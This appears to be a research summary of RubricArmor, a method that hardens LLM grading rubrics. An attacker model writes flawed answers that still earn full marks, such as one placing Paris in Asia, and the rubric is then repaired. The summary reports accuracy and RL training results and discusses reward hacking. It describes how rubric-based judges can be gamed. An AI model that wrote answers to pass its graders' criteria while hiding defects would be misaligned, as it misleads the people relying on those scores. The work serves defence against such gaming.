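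1. An attacker, also a language model, writes a bad answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion. The attack succeeds if a judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
2. A repair model revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

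In one example, the question is about the capital of France. The first rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer a higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The concrete bad answer seems to matter, perhaps because the judges can check whether it gets past the rubric. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one test suite.

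The researchers then trained three small models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6%, while the best earlier method on the full set of pairs reached 31.9%. Without the length adjustment, the earlier method was slightly ahead, with 40.0% to RubricArmor's 39.6%. This suggests that less of RubricArmor's gain came from longer answers than the earlier method's did.

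Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They did not track the reward and an independent score through training, so it is not known whether the two would still diverge in a longer run. A language model also decides which defects are serious, and its mistakes can end up in the rubric. The attacker finds only the defects it tries. A check that Paris is not in Asia would not catch a different false statement, and a model in training can try far more answers than seven rounds of attack can.
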